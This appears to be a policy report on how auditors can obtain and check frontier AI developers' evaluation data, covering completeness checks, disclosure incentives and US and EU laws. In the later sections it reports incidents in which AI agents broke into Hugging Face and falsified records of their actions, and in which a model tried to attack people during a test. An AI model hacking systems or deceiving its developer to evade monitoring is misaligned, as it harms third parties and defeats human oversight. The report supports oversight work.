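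The two sides' figures are closer than they seem. The best of 50 equally good variants scores about 2.25 standard errors above the average, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. Singh and colleagues' identical copies had margins of error of about ±20 points. If those are 95 percent margins, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 such copies would gain about 20 points. The bias is therefore real, but it is much smaller than 100 points and shrinks as votes accumulate.

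Arena is right that the gap between the identical copies was noise. But the experiment was meant to show that a developer benefits from noise if it can keep the higher score and discard the lower one. Arena also promised that a future policy would state that developers may test multiple variants, so the earlier policy evidently hadn't made this clear. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard that Arena runs.

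Arena also argued that it is good to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable when the variants really differ and the developer releases the one that scored best. But Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use. A developer could likewise report the safety test score of its safest variant and release a different one.

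Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to ban developers from retracting scores and to limit them to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena (as the platform was then called) published a policy in May 2025 that did neither. If a developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel, its score now counts as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive after release. The platform also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard. But it still gives the results for unreleased models only to their developers, so outsiders can't see how many scores a developer discarded.

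New votes are a good way to correct a lucky score because they act as a continuous retest. But for dangerous-capability tests, the developer usually publishes one score, which stands unless someone repeats the test.

### Checks for completeness

Auditors can use seven checks to find missing or altered evidence. The first three work best if the auditor arranges them before testing begins. An auditor who arrives afterwards can still ask for a list of runs, but will have to rely mostly on the other four.

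#### Before and during testing

The auditor first checks the developer's list of runs, which should give each run's start time, model version, score and reason for any exclusion. The list shows how many logged runs lie behind a published score, and gaps in the numbering may reveal deletions. It won't include runs that the developer filed under another project or never logged. To find those, the auditor needs a record kept for another purpose, such as the developer's computing bills. If the bills show enough computing for about 60 runs and the list has 40, the developer should explain the difference. METR similarly checked OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board.

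Developers can also register a test plan by giving the auditor a fixed description of the test before running it. The plan should state the number of runs, the tries allowed per problem, the grading rules and the valid reasons for discarding a run. The auditor can then tell if the developer changed the grading after seeing the scores, or stopped early because it liked the result. A plan can't reveal practice runs the developer did before registering it. It also doesn't improve a weak test, since a developer can faithfully follow a plan that gives the model too few tries.

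Time-stamped fingerprints let an auditor detect later edits and backdating. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a transcript from its fingerprint. The developer sends the auditor each transcript's fingerprint on the day of the run, and the auditor records the date. If the developer hands over the transcript months later, the auditor recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the one received earlier. If the developer sent 40 fingerprints but supplies only 30 files, the auditor can also tell which ten are missing.

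Fingerprints don't help if a file was already false or incomplete when the developer created the fingerprint, or if the developer never sent one. But they take almost no effort to create and reveal no secrets, so a developer has little reason to refuse to provide them.

#### After testing

A random sample is useful when the auditor can't read everything. The auditor should choose the files, and only after the developer has committed to a full list, because otherwise the developer could leave awkward files off it. A sample is good at catching common problems but can easily miss a rare one, such as a single run in which the model did something alarming. If the auditor reads 30 files from a large set and finds nothing wrong, as many as one in ten files in the set could still be bad, since a sample of that size would miss them all about 4 percent of the time.

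In a rerun, the auditor repeats some or all of the test. This catches invented scores and large errors, and gives the auditor its own estimate, but it is a poor way to prove that a developer picked its lowest run. Suppose the developer reported 45 percent and the auditor's ten reruns average 50. The auditor's average is accurate to within about 2 points, but the developer's single run could have been 5 points low by chance, so the auditor can correct the score but can't show that the developer chose it.

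Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with scores from its own runs. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta reported 69.8 percent and Epoch AI measured 67. For Grok 4, the figures were 87.5 and 87, and for one Mistral model, the developer's score was lower than Epoch AI's. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The results are mildly reassuring, but they cover one model per developer on a test that many outsiders can repeat. Developers have much more room to be selective with private tests of dangerous capabilities.

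A rerun also repeats any flaw in the test. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that developers sometimes leave out crucial tools, and that models sometimes give up too early or put their answers in the wrong format. Users could fix such problems, so a low score caused by them would understate the danger. An auditor who copied the set-up would get the same low score and might wrongly take it as confirmation. The auditor would do better to run the test twice, once as the developer did and once with the problems fixed.

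Goyal and colleagues cite several studies in which a company under audit could manipulate the evidence it returned, so an auditor who reruns a test on the developer's servers can't assume the answers are genuine.

Staff interviews can reveal runs that appear in no record. The auditor should interview the people who ran the test one at a time, without their managers, and ask specific questions. "What happened on the Tuesday before the final run?" will usually get a more useful answer than "Did you give us everything?" Interviews can also provide innocent explanations for gaps that look suspicious. But staff may not know everything, may forget, or may protect their employer, so the auditor should check their answers against the logs.

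The last check is a signed statement of completeness, in which a named senior employee confirms that the developer supplied everything in a defined category. Whoever signs has a reason to ask colleagues first, so the statement catches careless omissions. It won't stop a determined liar, but it makes it harder to call a later discovery a misunderstanding. If the statement covers only "all relevant runs", the developer decides what is relevant. A better statement covers every run of the named test between two dates, on any version of the model, including runs that crashed or that staff considered invalid. It also lists any exceptions.

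The checks work best in combination. A random sample is only as reliable as the list it is drawn from, and the list is easier to trust if it matches the fingerprints and the computing bills. An auditor limited to one check should usually ask for the list, because they can use it to decide what to request next.

### Wording a finding when evidence is missing

Staufer and colleagues recommend that an evaluation report explain its limitations, its assumptions and the reasons for its methods. Of the 20 reports they examined, 18 acknowledged limitations but only 12 stated any assumptions. Reports also tended to discuss both in general terms without connecting them to particular choices. When data are missing, an assumption about them may determine the conclusion, so that assumption should appear next to the figure it affects.

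Take the 40 runs again, with a threshold of 20 percent. An auditor could mislead readers without writing anything false:

> We reviewed 30 runs of the test. The model behaved dangerously in 10 percent of them, well below the developer's threshold of 20 percent. We found no evidence that the model exceeds the threshold.

The first problem is that readers don't learn that the auditor asked for 40. The second sentence then compares a partial result with a threshold for the whole test. "No evidence" is accurate, but the evidence would be in the ten runs the auditor never saw. A careful finding could read:

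> We asked the developer for all 40 runs of the test and received 30. The model behaved dangerously in 3 of the 30. The developer told us that the other ten contain customer data, but it declined to supply redacted copies or to say how many were dangerous. The rate for all 40 runs is therefore between 7.5 and 32.5 percent, so we cannot tell whether it is below the developer's threshold of 20 percent. It would reach the threshold if five or more of the missing runs were dangerous. This finding applies only to the version of the model tested in May.

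In this version, the auditor reports that the developer turned down two easy ways to settle the question and lets readers draw their own conclusions. The auditor doesn't accuse the developer of hiding anything, because the auditor doesn't know that it did. The last sentence follows another recommendation from Staufer and colleagues, to state when a finding goes out of date, for example after a developer trains the model further.

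If the developer never replied, the auditor should give the dates of its requests and write that it received no answer. Saying that the developer refused would be wrong, and saying that it has no such evidence would be a guess. The auditor can still call the developer's safety claim unsupported, since that describes the evidence and not the developer's motives. A regulator that must decide anyway may reasonably plan for the top of the range, but it should present that as a precaution, not as a finding that 32.5 percent of the runs were dangerous.

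## Incentives that raise voluntary compliance

Without a legal duty, developers might still share evaluation data with auditors in response to public embarrassment, customers, money or the prospect of a law. There is little evidence from AI on how well these pressures work, because there are few companies and several pressures usually changed at once. But governments and researchers have made voluntary requests in other fields for decades, and in some cases someone counted how many could have answered, which makes it possible to calculate the share that did.

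### A voluntary request with a rule behind it

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to publish basic safety data on the 2,782 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. According to EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, 43 percent of such chemicals had no public data on basic toxicity. Before EPA could order tests, it had to show that a chemical might be dangerous or was reaching people or the environment in large amounts, which is hard to do without data. In *High Hopes, Low Marks*, Denison (2007) counted about 200 chemicals for which EPA had compelled testing in 30 years.

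EPA offered to leave a chemical out of a planned rule ordering tests if a company "sponsored" it by promising to publish the data. Sponsors could also propose to assess similar chemicals as a group, which the rule wouldn't allow. Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* gives December 1, 1999 as the last day to sign up before EPA would start requiring tests.

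By July 2007, companies had sponsored 1,899 (88 percent) of the 2,164 chemicals that remained after EPA dropped some and foreign governments took on others. But by then, two and a half years after the deadline, they had finished the data for only 959, or 44 percent of the 2,164. For most of those 959, the sponsor itself had decided that the data were complete.

The threat turned out to be weak. EPA took more than five years to finish its first test rule, which covered only 16 of the 265 chemicals that nobody had sponsored. In 2012, the agency was still proposing rules for the last 45 (Environmental Defense Fund, 2012). Most companies that ignored the request in 1999 therefore faced no order to test eight years later. They couldn't have known this when they decided whether to sign up, which may be why the threat was more effective at getting companies to promise data than to deliver it.

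Denison worked for Environmental Defense, a campaign group that had helped launch the programme, so he had a stake in its outcome. His sponsorship figures are consistent with EPA's own from 2004, but his judgements of quality are more debatable. He reports that his group or EPA thought more testing was or might be needed in 83 percent of the plans they reviewed, and that his group's average grade for new plans fell sharply over time.

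EPA found that 59 percent of the existing data that companies reported under the programme, more than 6,800 studies, had not been public before. An AI developer may likewise have test results that it would release if somebody asked for them specifically.

After 1998, another 574 chemicals reached the volume covered by EPA's programme, and the chemical industry ran its own voluntary programme for them. Companies sponsored 40 percent of these chemicals, less than half the rate under EPA's programme. The lack of a regulator is a likely reason, though companies may also have lost interest by then.

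The other comparison is between two reporting routes. Companies that reported directly to EPA sent it a test plan, which the agency posted online for anyone to criticise. Companies could instead report through an international programme that required no public plan. By July 2007, companies had made a first submission for 97 percent of chemicals on the direct route and 52 percent of those on the international one. Public scrutiny may explain part of the gap, but international reports also took longer because a government had to review each one before others saw it. The gap was smaller for final submissions, at 54 percent on the direct route and 45 percent on the international one.

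### Voluntary requests without a rule

Britain and the United States later tried voluntary reporting for nanomaterials, which consist of particles so small that a familiar substance can behave in unfamiliar ways. The British environment department, Defra, opened its scheme in September 2006 to gather evidence for a debate about suitable controls. It had consulted more than 120 interested parties on the plan and received 37 replies (Defra, 2009). According to Denison (2009), in *Nano reporting goes mandatory*, the scheme attracted 11 submissions in two years. Nine came from industry and two from universities.

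EPA started its own programme in January 2008 and contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations by letter, by phone and in meetings. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) lists 29 companies and associations that had sent information by December 2008, covering 123 materials. Even if all 29 were among those EPA contacted, the response rate was below one in five. Most of the 29 described their materials and how they used them, but very few sent toxicity studies. Only four companies agreed to join further testing.

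EPA estimated what was on the market by combining a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials with a research centre's inventory of consumer products. It concluded that companies hadn't reported about 90 percent of the materials likely to be on sale. The entries in both sources were unverified, so the estimate is rough, but it is much more informative than the number of submissions. An auditor can similarly list a developer's releases from news reports before asking which ones the developer tested.

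EPA nevertheless called the programme successful, saying it had learned things sooner than it otherwise would have. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that EPA had ignored advice to prepare mandatory rules alongside the voluntary programme.

| Request | Could have taken part | Took part | Pressure behind the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, high-volume chemicals | 2,164 chemicals | 88% promised, 44% finished | Planned rule for chemicals without a sponsor |
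| Industry's follow-on programme | 574 chemicals | 40% promised | The industry's own encouragement |
| EPA, nanomaterials | More than 150 companies contacted | 29 submitters | No rule in preparation |
| Defra, nanomaterials | Unknown | 11 submissions | Controls still under discussion |

The table fits the view that companies answer when they expect a rule to follow, but doesn't prove it, because the requests differed in other ways. High-volume chemicals were mostly familiar products, and companies had old studies on file. Many nanomaterials were new or still in research, so companies had fewer results to send and more reason to hide them from competitors. Many companies that reported to EPA claimed some of the information was confidential.

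In this respect AI is closer to nanomaterials. A toxicity study of a common solvent reveals little to a rival, but a full account of how a developer tested and trained a model might reveal more. AI also changes faster than chemicals do. EPA gave chemical companies about six years, while Anthropic launched two models within three weeks in September 2026. If a regulator took five years to carry out its threat, its rules would cover models that were no longer used. But AI has so few leading developers that a regulator can list and contact all of them, which neither nanomaterials programme could do.

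### Codes without penalties

The US chemical industry's main trade association created a code called Responsible Care in 1989, as public opinion of the industry worsened. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used the code to test whether companies' promises to police one another work without punishment. All of the association's members, about 180 companies that together made most of the industry's output, had to adopt the code. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no target for how much pollution a company should cut.

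Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check these reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. King and Lenox compared members with companies outside the association and concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit penalties.

King and Lenox describe a problem with voluntary codes that applies well to AI pledges. If a code is open to everyone and nobody checks performance, the worst companies have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look like the rest. Companies can also adopt the code on paper and skip the work. King and Lenox call the result a "smoke screen". An auditor learns very little from a developer's signature on a pledge if the developers with the weakest testing have signed it too.

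AI developers may also comply more reliably than chemical companies did, because there are fewer of them. King and Lenox describe an older theory that small groups cooperate more easily, since one or two members may value the result enough to bear most of the burden. A dozen developers can also watch each other more closely than 180 chemical companies could.

Reciprocal sharing would give each developer a reason to contribute, because it would see the others' test methods or incident reports only if it shared its own. The chemical programme offers limited support for this approach. Companies formed 103 consortia to sponsor chemicals and share the work, but several companies often make the same chemical, so one set of data serves them all. Each AI model belongs to one developer, and its results are less useful to other developers and reveal more about the developer that shares them. Competition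 law can also limit such arrangements. King and Lenox note that it often restricts the penalties an industry can impose on its members.

Even if reciprocal sharing worked, an outside auditor might gain nothing from it, because developers could exchange incident reports privately. The auditor would benefit only if the terms required developers to send it a copy.

### When someone asks a scientist for the data

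Scientists often promise in their papers to share data on request. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak tested these promises in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022). They examined every article that 333 journals from one publisher released in January 2019. The journals required authors to state whether their data were available, and in 1,792 articles the authors said they would share. The researchers wrote to all of these authors.

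metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable* quotes the results. Only 254 authors replied, or 14 percent, and 123 sent the data, or 7 percent. Silence was therefore by far the commonest way to break the promise. There were 1,538 authors who never answered and 131 who answered without sending the data. Anyone who got a reply had nearly an even chance of getting the data too.

These rates are far below those for AI questionnaires, such as the 2026 survey that five of nine developers answered. But the questionnaires asked companies to describe what they do, while Gabelica and colleagues asked for raw data. Raw data are closer to what an auditor wants, so the 7 percent rate gives reason to doubt promises to share "on request", but it is a poor guide to how AI developers will behave. A scientist who ignores a stranger's email loses nothing, and may have changed jobs or lost the files. An AI developer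 has staff who can answer and a reputation to protect, but also more to lose from sharing.

#### Standard forms and better guidance

A standard report template shows a developer what to supply and makes gaps easy to see. Medical journals tried something similar in 2018, when a group of leading journals began requiring clinical trial reports to include a data sharing statement. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials from before the policy with 65 from after it. None of the earlier trials had a detailed statement, and 11 of the later ones did. The researchers then asked for the data and obtained them for two trials in each group.

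Five of those 11 statements offered the data on request. The researchers followed the instructions in each but couldn't reach anyone. With 65 trials in each group, the study could have missed a modest improvement, but it rules out a large one.

The British nanomaterials scheme had a similar result. Bergeson (2007), in *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*, reports that an official committee thought clearer guidance would raise participation. The scheme had nine submissions at the time. It still had nine the following May (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*), and it closed that September with 11.

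Reporting templates seem to do little when a developer doesn't want to report at all. They probably help more when a developer reports only some of its results, because the template makes the omissions visible. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, could work this way. Few companies release enough models for a proper before-and-after study, but anyone could compare one developer's reports on the same items before and after it adopts the standard.

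### Recent changes among AI developers

#### Disclosures after the first transparency index

After the first transparency index, the average score rose sharply and developers disclosed many things they hadn't published before. The researchers first asked companies for reports in 2024, so the new disclosures are much stronger evidence that asking works than that a poor ranking embarrasses developers into disclosing more. Political attention to AI was also growing at the time.

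Ranking companies appears not to have had a strong effect, since high-ranked companies did not keep their places. Stanford HAI compares the six companies that appeared in all three editions. Among them, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first. AI21 Labs may well have reacted to its low rank, but Meta and OpenAI evidently either didn't mind losing their high ranks or minded disclosing more. The researchers conclude that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

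A company can raise its rank in the Future of Life Institute's index partly by answering the institute's survey. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company answers, and the answers supply evidence for other indicators. Meta answered the survey in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Rewarding replies is a sensible incentive, but a change in rank can't show that the ranking led a company to reply.

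Naming companies that don't reply takes less work than ranking them. EPA posted scans of every company's reply to its request, and Denison published the names of companies that made chemicals without a sponsor. The number of such chemicals fell from 330 in 2004 to 265 in 2007. This is weak evidence that naming companies works, because some of the fall may have come from EPA taking chemicals off the list. Denison also criticised EPA and the industry for never publishing a running count of who had delivered, and his own group ended up producing one. A similar log for AI would need only the date of each request, the date of the reply and a list of what arrived.

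#### Fuller safety frameworks before legal deadlines

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This looks similar to the chemical industry, where companies volunteered before a rule arrived. The timing suggests that the deadlines may have contributed, but the companies also had more dangerous models to write about, and most had already promised in Seoul to publish frameworks.

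Mistral is based in the European Union and faces the same European deadlines, but the institute was still urging it to publish a full framework, so legal deadlines can't have been enough by themselves. They may mainly affect companies that already have a safety team to write one, or Mistral may have expected lenient treatment.

The institute's reviewers also doubted how much the new documents would achieve. Some of the documents lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. A longer framework still gives an auditor more statements to check.

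#### Offers of embedded access after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model tried to attack real people during a British test. By mid-October both companies had promised outside evaluators employee-like access and had evaluators working inside. Embarrassment probably explains much of OpenAI's decision to do this.

Anthropic, however, had hosted an embedded evaluator in March, four months before either incident, and may already have been planning a larger arrangement. The companies were also negotiating with the White House over the safety accord, OpenAI had received a critical letter from a senator's office, and each company could see what the other was offering. OpenAI endorsed editorial independence within about a week of Anthropic's chief executive doing so, which looks more like competition than remorse. All of these pressures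 could have contributed, and two companies are too few to separate their effects. If the offers were mainly a response to embarrassment, they should shrink as attention to the incidents fades, so an auditor would benefit from signing long contracts now.

#### Weakened pledges

But the same July assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached a danger line. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute told Anthropic to reverse the change, made in the third version of its policy. Anthropic still got the highest grade of the nine companies, a C+, so a company can weaken its most demanding promise and still rank first.

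A developer that keeps a pledge to pause could lose its place in the market, while sending an auditor ten transcripts takes very little effort. The finding therefore doesn't show that companies have become less willing to share data. But all four companies published fuller frameworks while weakening what was arguably the most important commitment in them. Incentives that reward publication may well lead companies to publish more without making firmer commitments.

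Some developers have said they will pause development only if their rivals do, and they may start saying the same about sharing transcripts. An auditor who expects this could ask several developers for the same item on the same terms and tell each one which others have agreed.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

A large customer can refuse to buy until it sees test results, and an insurer can refuse cover or charge more without them. This gives both leverage over the developer that most auditors lack. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win over both groups, though this is a forecast.

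The transparency index gives a little support to the idea that business customers encourage disclosure, since its three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, whose lawyers tend to ask questions. But Cohere also sells mainly to businesses and declined to take part. Business customers may care more about copyright and privacy than about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

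What buyers ask for strongly affects voluntary compliance. King and Lenox observed that some ethical investment funds rewarded companies for adopting industry codes, although there was little evidence that the codes worked. Such rewards encourage companies to sign a code, but not necessarily to follow it. A bank that asks its AI supplier for the list of test runs behind a safety claim might get the list, but will probably have to keep it confidential. An auditor could ask such a customer to add a contract term requiring the supplier to answer auditors too.

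Governments are also customers, and could refuse to buy from developers that withhold evaluation records. This should discourage delay, since the developer wants the contract by a certain date. It would have less effect on a company that can do without the sale. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. That dispute was over military use, not data, but it shows that a leading developer will turn down government money over terms it dislikes. A government that badly wants the best model may also drop the condition before the developer gives in.

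### Safe harbour and payment

Researchers who test a released model without a contract may break its terms of use, for example by trying to get dangerous answers from it. The developer could close their accounts or sue them. A legal safe harbour, promised by the developer or set in law, protects researchers from both if they test in good faith and report what they find responsibly.

Legal safe harbour helps outsiders collect some of the evidence themselves, so a developer's refusal to share matters less. It doesn't persuade the developer to share more. Outsiders can test whether a public chatbot's safeguards hold, but they can't find out how many test runs the developer discarded or what a model did inside the company. Developers have already accepted part of the idea through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with bounties that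 cover catastrophic risks. Nobody seems to have counted how many more problems outsiders report after a developer offers legal protection, although a developer could easily do this from its own records.

Paying a developer's costs addresses a narrower problem, though it might help with a company like the one that told the transparency index its team was too busy. In the study of surgical trials, 11 research teams that had no sharing statement replied but refused to share. Five said they lacked ethical approval, two were already sharing with another group, three hadn't understood the project, and only one said it lacked time. A clearer letter might therefore have helped more than payment.

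Paying the largest developers to share evaluation data would make almost no difference. OpenAI gave METR free model use for the Hugging Face investigation, and it would hardly have shared more if METR had paid for the staff time. These companies fear leaks and lawsuits, and an auditor can't afford to insure them against either. Payment is more likely to work with a small developer that has, say, three safety staff. The auditor could offer to pay for a contractor to redact the files, so the developer could no longer cite a lack of staff as a reason not to share them.

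### Choosing an incentive

The ratings below are judgements about how well the evidence supports an effect on AI developers. "Cost" means the cost to whoever applies the pressure.

| Mechanism | Strength of evidence | Cost | Type of non-response it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect of regulation | Moderate for promises to share; weak for full and timely delivery | High, because the threat must be credible | Silence and refusal |
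| Public ranking | Moderate for asking companies and showing them drafts; weak for the rank itself | Medium | Silence and partial responses |
| Naming companies that don't reply | Weak | Very low | Silence and delay |
| Standard templates | Moderate evidence that they don't win over the unwilling; little on whether they make reports fuller | Low | Partial responses and selective sharing |
| Reciprocal sharing | Weak | Medium, including legal advice on competition | Refusal for fear that rivals will benefit |
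| Customers, insurers and investors | Weak | Low for an auditor, if a buyer agrees to help | Silence and refusal |
| Government procurement | Very weak | Medium, since the government may lose a supplier | Refusal and delay |
| Safe harbour for researchers | Untested as a way to get data | Low | None directly; outsiders can test released models without a reply |
| Payment of costs | Weak | Low for a small request | Silence and delay from lack of staff |

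## Legal duties and powers to demand data

An outside auditor has almost no legal remedy when a developer doesn't answer its requests. Regulators and state attorneys general hold most of the powers to demand data. Auditors benefit when these authorities make a developer publish information, or when a law requires the developer to hire an auditor. Developers can have four kinds of legal duty: to publish information, to report incidents, to admit an independent auditor and to answer an information request.

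The table shows the main AI laws as of early December 2026, along with the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. The American measures define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

| Law | Duties | Who must comply | From when | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Publish a summary of training data; report serious incidents; answer information requests; open models to official evaluation | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; incident reports only for models with "systemic risk" | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
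| California, SB 53 | Publish; report incidents | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Publish; report incidents | Much the same as California | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish; report incidents; admit an auditor | Much the same as California | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
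| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Publish; report incidents; admit auditors; give the government the licensed verifiers' full reports | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, with more duties for the largest | Mostly one year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day |

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their computing threshold may become outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Under the federal bill, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

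A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

### What developers must publish

The state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer's report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. Developers don't have to publish prompts, transcripts or a list of runs, so an auditor who wants to check a reported score still has to ask for them.

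The EU AI Act requires even less public disclosure about safety tests. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but they must provide their technical documentation on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on their models.

The definitions in state laws would have settled some of the disputes of 2025. In Illinois, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, whatever it calls the release. Google therefore could not have justified the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental". A release to a few approved partners also counts, unless its main purpose is research, development or evaluation. Some developers will probably interpret that exception broadly enough to cover previews.

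California and Illinois also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Illinois text doesn't limit the ban to published documents, so it could cover a developer's written answer to an auditor. That is a good reason to get important answers in writing, but only the state attorney general can sue.

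### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's law

California's incident-reporting duty reportedly didn't cover the break-in because, as Goyal and colleagues note, the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Illinois uses almost the same definition, which covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
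- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

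Nobody died or was injured in the break-in, and no one has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to applying, since METR found that some agents had falsified records of their actions. OpenAI could answer that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, but a test designed to elicit hacking isn't necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI could also point out that the falsified records were obvious, small-scale trials, which makes it hard to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

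OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the incident in its home state.

The federal bill drops the requirement of death or injury for loss of control, so the break-in would probably count. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) goes further and recommends that developers also report near misses. Reporting near misses would give regulators earlier warning, but a vague definition would leave developers to decide what counts.

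Incident reports contain little evidence, even when they are prompt. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and Illinois gives them 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An Illinois report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the annual summaries that start in 2029 will be anonymous, so an auditor may never learn which developer reported an incident.

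### Auditors that developers must admit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year and give it all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking.

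These rights are much stronger than most voluntary evaluators have had, but the law has four weaknesses:

- The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer with a weak framework could pass.
- The developer chooses the auditor, and the state doesn't license auditors.
- The developer redacts the report before publishing it, and state officials receive only the redacted copy. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but the law provides for no independent check of them.
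- The penalty section covers a failure to have an audit, but doesn't specifically mention withholding a file from the auditor. The attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the file wasn't the audit the law requires.

#### The federal bill

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would address most of these weaknesses for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They would need an annual compliance audit, like the one in Illinois, and continuing assessment by a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether it follows its own policy.

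The developer would have to give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request, or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not filter it first. The report would have to describe any material limits on the verifier's access. Officials could also obtain the supporting material, review redactions they thought too broad, and order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

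Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on July 23, 2026, and its referral to two House committees the same day, with no later action. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Passing the bill would involve a trade-off, because it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. That would probably displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal law. Federal duties can also end quickly. As Kolt and colleagues describe, an order from President Biden required developers to give the government results of "red-team testing", but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

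#### The European code

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers that sign the Act's Code of Practice commit to ensuring that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, quoted by Charnock and colleagues).

The Code makes two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions for safety. It can also go ahead without outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator but couldn't appoint one, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The shortage of evaluators makes the second exception important. An evaluator that wants to take part should offer its services early and in writing, so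 that a developer can't later say nobody was available.

### How regulators have used their powers

#### European information requests

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The Commission can fine a developer for failing to comply or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

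If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through a query interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, which could give outside evaluators legally backed access.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 developers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright. The copyright requests focused on companies that had skipped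 voluntary talks with the AI Office or hadn't published training-data summaries.

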